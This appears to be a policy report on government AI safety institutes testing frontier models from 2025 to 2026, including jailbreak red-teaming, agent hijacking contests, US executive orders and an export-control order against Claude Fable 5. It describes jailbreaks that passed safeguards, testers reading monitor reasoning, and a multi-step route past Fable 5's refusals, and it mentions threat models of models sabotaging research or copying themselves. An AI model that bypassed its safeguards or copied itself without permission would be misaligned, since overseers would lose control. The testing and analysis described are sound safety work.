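Both companies gave the institutes' testers months of access and inside information about the safeguards. The testers reported flaws privately and quickly, then attacked the new version after the company made changes. At the busiest times, Anthropic was in daily contact with the testers.

Tests of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, suggest that this approach found flaws that shorter tests missed. FAR.AI, a private research group, attacked the model for 80 hours in one week but found no jailbreak that passed every safeguard and still produced high-quality answers. In another test, 19 people with doctorates in biological fields spent about 380 hours and reported 46 jailbreaks. OpenAI considered the information from only three of them useful for making weapons, and said its monitor would have blocked all three. The British institute found a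 jailbreak that passed every layer of safeguards. Its inside information may explain only part of the difference, because it had also worked with OpenAI for months.

A drawback of inside information is that a tester who can read the monitor's reasoning may find flaws that almost no real attacker would discover. Attackers may have more time than testers, so these flaws could still cause harm, but their practical importance is harder to judge.

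Testers can check a fix by repeating the original attack. If the attack worked half the time before the fix and each attempt is independent, ten failures in a row would be good evidence that the company had stopped it, because the chance of that happening without a fix is 1 in 1,024. But the company might not have stopped similar attacks, so testers also need to look for new ones, which takes much longer.

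NIST reported that in a public competition, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running 13 frontier models, and at least one attack succeeded against each model. It had also warned, after earlier experiments, that tests must adapt as developers fix known attacks. A product can therefore remain vulnerable to hijacking even after its developer fixes every such attack that an institute reports.

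OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) later described similar steps as part of the company's own routine. OpenAI said that it reproduced reported jailbreaks, fixed them and tested again, and that it would keep running automated attacks after release. These checks are useful, but a company's retest of its own fix is not independent confirmation.

The institutes' role in this cycle also depends on developers continuing to give them access. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that in September 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from British testing before its release. The British institute could still find flaws later, but Anthropic could no longer fix them before anyone used the model.

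### Why the companies acted

The institutes reported specific flaws, which developers could fix without first agreeing on how much harm they might cause. For example, CAISI could demonstrate its attack on ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI could see which protections had failed. A finding that a model has become too capable in biology is much harder to act on, because the developer may dispute both the danger and the remedy.

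Most of the fixes probably also cost little compared with leaving the flaws in place. A hijacked agent could harm OpenAI's own customers, so the company had a commercial reason to act even if it ignored the public interest. OpenAI also had a team for repairing universal jailbreaks found on social media, through its own monitoring or by outside researchers in its bug bounty programme. It might well have fixed the same flaws if a private researcher had reported them.

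Anthropic's redesign is a partial exception, since it presumably took more work than a patch. But a company that sells access to its models needs working safeguards, and Anthropic did not have to withdraw a product or abandon a launch. No release was at stake in CAISI's case either, because ChatGPT Agent was already public.

The institutes and the companies wanted much the same result, so these cases provide little evidence about whether an institute needs legal powers. Those powers would matter more if an institute wanted to delay a launch against the developer's wishes.

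### Findings that could have delayed a launch

OpenAI's system cards contain two cases that came closer to such a conflict. The table compares them with the cases from the September accounts.

| Product and safeguard | Developer's response | Retest by an institute | Situation at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, protection against attackers | Fix within one business day | None reported | Product already public |
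| ChatGPT Agent, biological misuse | Patches for seven universal jailbreaks | Repeated rounds, with more planned after launch | All seven patches in place |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, classifiers | Patches and a redesign | Continued testing, but no results for the redesign | No delay reported |
| GPT-5, biological misuse | Patch for a jailbreak that passed every layer | No result reported for this patch | Patch unfinished |
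| GPT-5.5, cyberattacks | Several updates after a universal jailbreak | Unable to check the final version | Final version unverified |

The British institute's jailbreak for GPT-5 evaded all the biological safeguards. OpenAI said in the system card that the flaw "is being patched", and released the model anyway. It argued that anyone developing the jailbreak would have set off many warnings and eventually lost their account.

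This argument depends on how well bans work. During its tests of ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI ran two days of testers' activity through its enforcement process, and staff banned the accounts of all the active testers. This is some evidence that the company could detect attacks, but OpenAI did not report whether those testers had tried to hide their activity or return with new accounts. In *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside review of the product's safeguards, ailabwatch doubted that bans would be effective and pointed out that even after OpenAI's fixes, it was unclear how hard new vulnerabilities would be to find.

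In April 2026, British testers developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. It worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the version it provided for checking had a configuration problem, so the institute could not verify the final safeguards. OpenAI released the model without that verification.

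OpenAI had some other evidence that the final safeguards worked, because they blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from separate tests by outside experts. But the missing check still mattered because GPT-5.5, with its refusals reduced, was among the strongest models at hacking that the institute had tested, and it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. OpenAI did not say whether the institute had asked for more time, or how long another check would have taken. A retest mattered more in June 2026, when the US government placed Claude Fable 5 under an export-control order.

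OpenAI limited the first release of its next model family, GPT-5.6, at the US government's request. After showing officials its plans and the models' capabilities, it began with a small group of trusted partners whose names it shared with the government. This case comes closest to officials influencing the timing of a release. But OpenAI did not name a finding by CAISI or the British institute as the reason. Officials may have acted on CAISI's work, other evidence or a general wish for caution.

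Even delaying a model's release can be too late to address some risks. METR, the non-profit evaluator, tested GPT-5 for dangers such as models sabotaging AI research or copying themselves without permission. It found these unlikely, but noted that if it had found a significant risk, the best time to act would have passed before it received the model. Such dangers can arise when a company uses a model internally or someone steals its weights, and delaying the public release prevents neither. OpenAI included this criticism in the GPT-5 system card. The criticism applies equally to an institute that receives a model shortly before launch.

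These cases show that OpenAI was willing to launch while a fix was unfinished or an independent check was missing. No institute publicly asked a developer to postpone a release in any of them, so they do not show how a developer would respond to such a request.

### How much the institutes confirmed

Britain's AI Security Institute published a short statement, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, on the same day as the two companies' posts. The institute confirmed that both companies had given it in-depth access, including to private tools and details of their safeguards. It referred readers to the companies' posts for the flaws and fixes.

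NIST, CAISI's parent agency, followed on 25 September with *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), which credited CAISI's research and evaluations with "concrete security improvements" but also left the details to the companies. The two institutes therefore supported the general account but did not independently publish its most important figures. OpenAI was the source for CAISI's 50% success rate, the one-day fix, the number of British vulnerability reports and the British institute's favourable view of the final safeguards.

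The companies probably did not invent these results, because the institutes knew what had happened and promoted the posts. But the institutes had reasons to welcome a favourable account, because it showed that they were useful and helped protect their access.

The companies had their own reasons to publish. MLex's *OpenAI and Anthropic vulnerabilities found by US, UK safety institutes* (2025) noted that a California bill on disclosing safety-testing practices had just passed the state legislature. The timing may have been a coincidence, and a company hoping to avoid stricter laws could still publish an accurate account.

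In 2026, the British institute published its own evaluation of GPT-5.5, which included both the six-hour jailbreak and the institute's inability to check the final safeguards, as The Decoder reported. This was stronger confirmation because readers did not have to rely on the developer alone.

A larger problem is that a developer may publish only the flaws it fixed. If an institute reports 20 flaws and the developer fixes 12 and publishes only those, readers cannot tell this apart from a case where the institute reported 12 and the developer fixed them all. They need the total number of reported flaws to calculate how often the developer acts.

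Companies have a legitimate reason to keep unfixed flaws secret, since publishing them could help attackers. Even an honest company will therefore tend to publish its successes first. It may also never mention a recommendation that it rejected because the fix was expensive or would have delayed a launch. OpenAI did disclose the unfinished patch for GPT-5 and the failed check of GPT-5.5, but both disclosures concerned flaws that it had at least tried to fix.

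Without describing any attack, a developer could publish how many flaws each institute reported, how many were fixed, how long the fixes took, and how many passed an independent retest. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic provided such figures in September 2025.

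## January to early June 2026: agreements with five developers and a new determination by the NSA

Developers could patch most of the flaws that the institutes reported in 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, posed a harder problem because officials worried less about its safeguards than about how well it could hack. Anthropic did not release it to the public. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company shared it with the US government and, under a programme called Project Glasswing, with a few American technology companies and financial institutions whose software supports much of the internet.

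### The British tests of Mythos Preview

The first public government results came from Britain, in the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute began with hidden-flag hacking challenges like those it had set Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level ones. Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, averaged over five runs with up to 50 million tokens each. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so a token limit caps how long it can work.)

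These challenges test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines. The institute therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. It estimated that a person would need 20 hours to finish. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, using up to 100 million tokens in each. No model had completed it before. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the token limit, so an attacker who paid for more computing would probably get further.

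It failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which includes systems that run industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office part of the network, so the result showed little about its ability to attack industrial systems.

Both networks were easier targets than most real ones because they had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Staff had also given it access to the network and told it to attack. The institute claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access to the network.

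In May the AI Security Institute tested a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. With so few attempts, luck could explain some of these differences. Still, the institute concluded that a model's abilities can change substantially without a new release. An official judgement about one version may therefore be out of date a month later.

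The institute also estimated how quickly models were improving. It measured the length of hacking tasks, in expert working time, that a model could complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, that was 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or almost tripling each year. By February 2026 its estimate was a doubling every 4.7 months, or nearly a sixfold increase each year.

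Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded both trends, but the institute could not tell by how much. It had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. A test like this can no longer distinguish a very dangerous model from a slightly less dangerous one, so anyone who set an official threshold would need to keep building harder tests.

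The AI Security Institute addressed its published advice to possible victims, urging organisations to install security updates, control access to their systems and keep thorough logs. It did not publicly recommend that Anthropic change anything. Training the model further to refuse requests would have had limited value because its skills were equally useful to defenders, and Anthropic had already restricted access to the model.

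### How Washington reacted

Anthropic's Mythos model hastened a change in American policy that had already begun. Officials were working on a testing framework before Anthropic announced the model, according to an Axios report cited in *Trump administration seeks safety review for new AI models* (Gökmen, 2026). In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting about the risk to banks. "This new Anthropic model is very powerful," Bessent said afterwards, according to *Trump Calls off Signing New of Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (Associated Press, 2026).

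Bessent led much of the response, although CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department. Kahn cites press reports that the White House also stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies, and he describes this as an ad hoc licensing process for a single model. Officials examined OpenAI's restricted-access programme for GPT-5.5 less closely, although OpenAI's own tests and those of the British institute suggested that the model was almost as capable as Mythos.

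In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened to cancel Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon contract unless the company removed restrictions on using its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic refused, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*. By early May, however, the White House was looking for a way around this ban so that agencies could use Mythos, Gökmen reported. Officials wanted the model even though they saw it as a threat.

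### CAISI's agreements with five developers

On 5 May, NIST announced that CAISI had signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI now had agreements with five of the main American developers, but not with Meta, whose executives had attended the Bletchley summit.

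The agreements cover testing before release, assessment after release, and joint research. The tests before release can take place in classified settings and often use models with reduced safeguards. Specialists from other parts of government may take part, and they also give CAISI regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes to discuss AI and national security. These arrangements allowed CAISI to draw on secret knowledge that its own small staff lacked.

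NIST did not disclose how many of CAISI's more than 40 completed evaluations had revealed a serious risk, or how many had led a developer to change anything. It also left some questions from 2024 unanswered, such as how early the testers receive a model.

The purpose of the agreements had also widened. In 2024 the institute had promised feedback on possible safety improvements. The new agreements still support "voluntary product improvements", but they are also meant to inform the government about AI capabilities and international competition, which an evaluation can do even if the developer fixes nothing.

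CAISI changed directors during this period. Collin Burns left less than a week after taking office, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising he had once worked for Anthropic. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, succeeded him in April.

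The concern about a director judging a former employer's models was reasonable. But few people know how to test frontier models, and many of those who do learned at the companies that build the models. An institute that excludes them will find it harder to persuade developers that its findings are sound.

### From a reported mandatory review to a cancelled ceremony

In early May, the New York Times reported that the White House was discussing an executive order to create a government review of new models before release. A working group of officials and technology executives would design the review. Tom's Hardware relayed the story under a headline about mandatory vetting, but its article noted that some officials wanted the government to see models first without being able to block them. A White House official dismissed talk of an order as "speculation".

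The president's advisers disagreed about how far to go. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the one for new medicines, which the Food and Drug Administration must approve before sale. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, publicly rebuked him. Commerce and the intelligence agencies also fought over who would test the models, according to a Washington Post story that Kahn summarises. Commerce wanted CAISI to keep its leading role.

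The resulting seven-page draft, which Politico published on 22 May (PPC Land, 2026), favoured the security agencies. The Treasury would have run a voluntary review with support from the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the national cyber director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy at the White House (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Developers would have supplied their models between 14 and 90 days before public release, according to a New York Times account in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026).

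CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* quotes a former federal official on one reason for the change. The official said companies had done "a lot of hand holding" in earlier government tests, explaining what they expected each model to do, but agencies now felt able to examine models by themselves.

Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May. The White House called off the ceremony about three hbefore it was due to start, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he did not want to risk America's lead over China (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*).

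David Sacks, an investor who was Trump's AI adviser until March, had called him that morning. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who run companies that develop advanced models, reportedly made similar calls. Sacks argued that a voluntary review would become a licensing system in practice, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they supported the draft.

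Other Trump supporters wanted a stricter order. Steve Bannon and more than 60 others had signed a letter urging the president to require tests and approval before release. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such rules, 79% favoured government testing before release and 87% favoured a power to block models that threatened national security.

In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) took Sacks's objection seriously but thought the order's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. They accepted that a developer who took part might launch later than one who did not. They also doubted that CAISI could review models quickly enough, quoting policy analyst Neil Chilson's point that companies once released six in three months. But they argued that without an order, officials would still get access to models through private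 deals, on terms that changed from case to case. The White House's treatment of Mythos supports this argument.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, less than two weeks after the cancelled ceremony, as Fortune (2026) reported. The text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of it concerns the defence of computer networks. Section 3 covers the models themselves and gives officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the following procedure:

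1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark that measures how good a model is at advanced hacking. They must consult several other officials, including the director of NIST.
2. The NSA director determines the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
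4. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Officials must protect the company's secrets.
5. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The partners get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as banks and utilities.

Steps 3 to 5 are voluntary. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Sacks had objected to the order even though the May draft already contained this clause.

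Step 2 is slightly unclear. Grammatically, the NSA director seems to determine the threshold, but the order does not say which official applies it to a particular model. The law firm Ropes & Gray reads step 2 as giving the director the final decision on models too, which is the more practical reading because the NSA runs the classified tests.

The 30-day limit replaced the 90 days in the draft. Under the order, the period ends when the trusted partners receive the model, although Fortune described it as a period before public release. The public launch could come weeks later, which would give officials more time to act on a finding. But 30 days is a maximum, and the order sets no minimum. The British institute's first two stages of testing together take two to four weeks, so even the full 30 days would leave little time for a long study by experts.

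NIST has only a small part in this procedure. Its director advises on the design of the benchmark and the voluntary framework, but is not among the officials whom the NSA director must consult about the threshold. The order does not mention CAISI or appoint anyone to tell a developer about a dangerous result. Officials must share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which lets the officials decide when to share them and in how much detail.

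Section 3 differs most from NSM-25, the 2024 memorandum, in what happens after a determination. NSM-25 allowed the government to recommend a way to reduce the risk from the model. Under section 3, officials get access to the model and help choose its first users, but the section does not mention recommending changes to it. The main aim is to give defenders time to repair their systems before attackers can use the same model against them.

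Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model that broke into six of ten simulated hospital networks, submits it under the order. The NSA finds that it passes the classified threshold and studies it for 30 days. Companies that make hospital software then get Heron, use it to find flaws in their products, and repair as many as they can. After that, the developer can release Heron with whatever safeguards it chooses. Hospitals that installed the repairs would be safer, but those with old equipment would gain little. If Heron could give expert help with making a pathogen but had no hacking ability, section 3 would not apply to it.

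The Congressional Research Service also noted that developers might decline to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The order also provided no new money. Officials finished the framework in August but had not published it by mid-October, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

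### NSPM-11 and the end of the duty to warn

On 5 June, three days after the order, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Section 3(f) "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 and its associated guidance. The new memorandum mainly aims to get advanced AI to soldiers and intelligence officers quickly. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a shift from careful governance to speed of adoption. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) criticised the memorandum for paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

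The public text of NSPM-11 does not replace paragraph (e)(iv), the clause that made the US institute the main channel for warning developers about models that could significantly harm public safety. The text does not mention CAISI or NIST, and the Commerce Secretary is not among its 15 addressees. The repeal also ended NSM-25's requirements that agencies send the institute their safety-test results within 30 days and that the institute report to the president each year.

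Section 4(c) requires the NSA and several departments to form partnerships with "willing" companies. These may include sharing intelligence about threats and holding joint exercises in attacking AI systems. Their stated purpose is to protect American AI from attack and theft. An NSA official could still use such a partnership to warn a company that its model endangered the public, though no clause requires it. Agencies must also coordinate their dealings with companies "when practicable", a looser arrangement than the single point of contact in NSM-25.

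The White House memorandum also called for a classified annex within 90 days. The annex could include a duty to warn developers without outsiders knowing.

CAISI had lost a presidential mandate to deliver warnings on behalf of the whole government, but it could still report findings to developers through its agreements, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick's 2025 instruction still made it the industry's main contact. The loss probably mattered most for results CAISI had not produced itself. If the Energy Department found that a model could help design a nuclear weapon, neither NSPM-11 nor the June order required anyone to tell CAISI or the company.

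NSPM-11 does give officials one strong form of pressure. They must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, unless they grant a waiver. One of those policies is that no company should be able, without the government's approval, to disable or materially change an AI system that the armed forces rely on. Suppliers therefore have a clear financial reason to keep their models available to the military. The memorandum gives them no comparable reason to fix a danger to the public, and even a safety fix might need approval first if the military uses the model.

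### The two arrangements compared

| | NSM-25, paragraph (e)(iv) | Executive Order 14409, section 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end | 24 October 2024 to 5 June 2026 | From 2 June 2026 |
| Who decides | The US institute or another agency | The NSA director, after consulting other security and White House officials |
| What risk | Significant harm to public safety of any kind | Advanced hacking |
| What threshold | A phrase with no definition or measurement | A level on a classified benchmark |
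| Who tells the developer | Primarily the US institute | Nobody named; officials share assessments "as appropriate" |
| What follows | Findings and any recommended fixes, which the developer can decline | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days, then early access for trusted partners |
| What is public | The wording of the standard, but no duty to publish determinations | The outline of the procedure, but not the benchmark or threshold |

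### Should an intelligence agency make the judgement?

The NSA is an obvious choice to judge how well models can hack. Kahn notes that CAISI's experts do not necessarily have access to classified information or the advanced cyber skills found elsewhere in government. Officials need to know what attackers can already do to decide how much a model would help them, and an agency that monitors foreign hackers knows more about this than a standards body. CAISI's classified tests and the TRAINS Taskforce reduce the NSA's advantage, but they depend on other agencies lending their experts.

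A measured threshold also improves on the vague phrase in NSM-25. It would let officials notice when a series of small upgrades had made a model dangerous, which they could miss by comparing each version only with the previous one. Keeping the benchmark secret stops companies from training their models on the questions, and putting one official in charge makes clear who is responsible for a mistake.

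However, these advantages did not require removing the institute. Under NSM-25, the NSA could already make a determination, and the institute would then have told the developer. Biden's memorandum could have kept that arrangement and added a benchmark. The June order instead left the institute with no decisions of its own to make and no responsibility for explaining those of others.

A secret judgement is hard for a developer to act on. The 2025 fixes depended on OpenAI and Anthropic knowing which attack had worked and seeing which protection had failed. A company that learns only that its model has crossed a secret threshold cannot dispute the result or tell whether a change would bring the model back below it. Ropes & Gray warned that under the order, developers may not know beforehand whether a model will cross the threshold, and that the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria.

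The NSA gathers intelligence partly by breaking into foreign computer systems, so a model that finds unknown software flaws is useful to it. NSPM-11 also orders the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, to adopt the most advanced models quickly. The NSA may therefore want to use the same models whose danger it assesses, and it may learn of flaws that it would prefer nobody fixed. Section 3 offers some protection by having the Treasury and CISA share the work, because both want banks and other essential services to be secure.

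Ropes & Gray expected that some companies outside the United States would hesitate to hand a model to an American intelligence agency, and that their own governments might object. CAISI, as part of a civilian standards agency, would be easier for them to deal with. Frazier and Rozenshtein were more worried about favouritism within the United States, since officials who help choose the trusted partners can give some companies an advantage over their competitors. They still thought the threat was serious enough to justify these drawbacks.

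Secrecy also hampers public debate. When American officials argued about Mythos that spring, anyone could read how the British institute had tested it, including how many attacks it had completed and the fact that the simulated networks had no defenders. Nobody outside the government can check an NSA determination in this way. The public might learn that the agency had set its threshold too high only after an attack. If the threshold were too low, a developer would have to trust the agency that the delay was justified.

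## June 2026: the export-control order against Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, one week after President Trump rescinded NSM-25, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone that evening. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the order was the first known US use of export-control powers against a particular frontier model.

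### From release to shutdown, 9 to 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they were the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, for defensive security work. When someone asked Fable 5 about hacking or biology, classifiers could pass the request to the older, weaker Opus 4.8.

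Accounts differ on whether officials had accepted the release. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had notified the government several times and nobody had objected. But the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* relays an earlier report that the administration had tried to prevent the release. Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026) summarises a Washington Post report that the NSA was also pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Different agencies may have told Anthropic different things.

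Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, was testing Fable 5 that week. Its researchers found a way past the safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another subject. The officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke that day. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

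Officials say they spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's side says the company got a call at 1 p.m. and was given 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without further details. Chief executive Dario Amodei and his colleagues replied that the technique was simple and that other models could produce the same results. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

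### Why a rule about foreigners stopped the whole service

Export-control law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually imposes these requirements through published rules. It can also send an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

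The law also covers some transfers within the United States. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person there, the release counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Lutnick's letter treated access to the models as such a release. The letter applied to foreign nationals of every country, including foreign employees at Anthropic, but not to American citizens or permanent residents.

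Americans could therefore still legally use Fable 5, but Anthropic could not tell which users were American. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka noted that the company did not collect users' nationalities, partly to protect their privacy. Many customers had also built the model into their own software, so a request from an American company might come from a foreign employee. Herrera and Nolan report that Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties for violations. Anthropic had no time to build a system for checking nationality, so it shut off access for everyone.

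The letter's wording apparently covered friendly governments too. The British institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, but Anthropic would now have needed a licence before the institute's foreign staff could use the model again.

### The legal dispute

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown set out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item is at unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

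The main legal question was whether using a model over the internet counts as receiving an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had said that remote use of software was not an export if the user received no underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked this power.

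Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considered whether Commerce could reply that access gives away the technology itself, because a foreign company can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. But the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility does not make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make access to a model one.

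Alan Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, was more open to the government's case. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), he distinguished three things Commerce might try to control. A model's weights were the clearest fit, but ordinary users never receive them. Some answers, such as help with a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. Controlling all access was the hardest to justify and would require showing that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate.

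In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless presented the argument that if officials believed a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious choice was to stop access immediately and settle the technical dispute later. This is a reasonable argument for a short emergency measure, but it does not address whether access is an export. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

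On the second ground, Mayer Brown accepted that public evidence supported concern about foreign military intelligence, but called it unprecedented to use that concern against every foreign person in the world. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. Commerce lifted the order a week later, apparently before any court had ruled on it.

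### What the Amazon researchers found

Most public information about Amazon's report comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, a security expert who saw the report when Anthropic showed it to her. She described the experiment in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. The researchers asked Fable 5, Mythos and a Claude Opus model to review open-source code with known security flaws. Fable 5 refused at first, but the researchers used several manual steps to get it to write scripts for testing whether a repair worked.

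Anthropic also says that Fable 5 identified several flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws when the company gave them the same tasks. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

Moussouris denied that this was a jailbreak. Defenders have to find flaws, fix them and test the repairs, and she thought the researchers had got Fable 5 to do that. *'It's not a jailbreak'* (Ma, 2026) quotes her calling the order an "own goal" for national defence. Dozens of other security experts signed an open letter asking the government to restore Fable 5.

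The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that these results gave attackers little help, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could do. The researchers used code with known flaws, which many models can find, whereas officials feared Mythos's ability to find flaws that other models miss. A more informative test would apply the same technique to code whose flaws only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic said the technique had exposed no "Mythos-level" abilities, but it did not publish such a test.

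The exploit also does not fit well with Anthropic's description of the whole episode as routine defensive work. In July, Anthropic listed exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5's classifiers should block. The exploit may have been trivial, but the safeguards appear to have missed it.

On 12 June, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that officials had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. The statement also says that Anthropic had seen a demonstration of the technique and reviewed the report it believed was behind the order, so it probably knew what Amazon had done. But it lacked an official explanation of which result was dangerous and what change would be enough.

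### The government's reasons

David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, gave the fullest early defence of the order. According to Nolan (2026), he said a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw Fable 5, and that the administration had acted reluctantly. Rozenshtein quotes Sacks as saying the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

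Other officials complained mainly about Anthropic's attitude. One accused the company of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Sources told the broadcaster that the government described Fable 5 as the first test case for Executive Order 14409, the voluntary arrangement Trump signed on 2 June. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials said Anthropic had failed to "honor" that order. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything, and Anthropic said it had received explicit approval to deploy the model.

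Trust had already suffered over access to Mythos. Officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would receive it, and Anthropic later added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. Anthropic removed the company's access when asked. The White House said officials had threatened export controls over the matter, but a source close to Anthropic told Axios that Anthropic had acted without such a threat. Semafor also reported a suspicion that a Chinese-linked group had used Amazon's jailbreak, though it could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic told Semafor that officials had not raised Chinese access with the company.

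The dispute arose partly because Anthropic was describing what Amazon's technique had produced, while officials were also worried about the abilities a better technique might release. One official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they had not reached Mythos's level.

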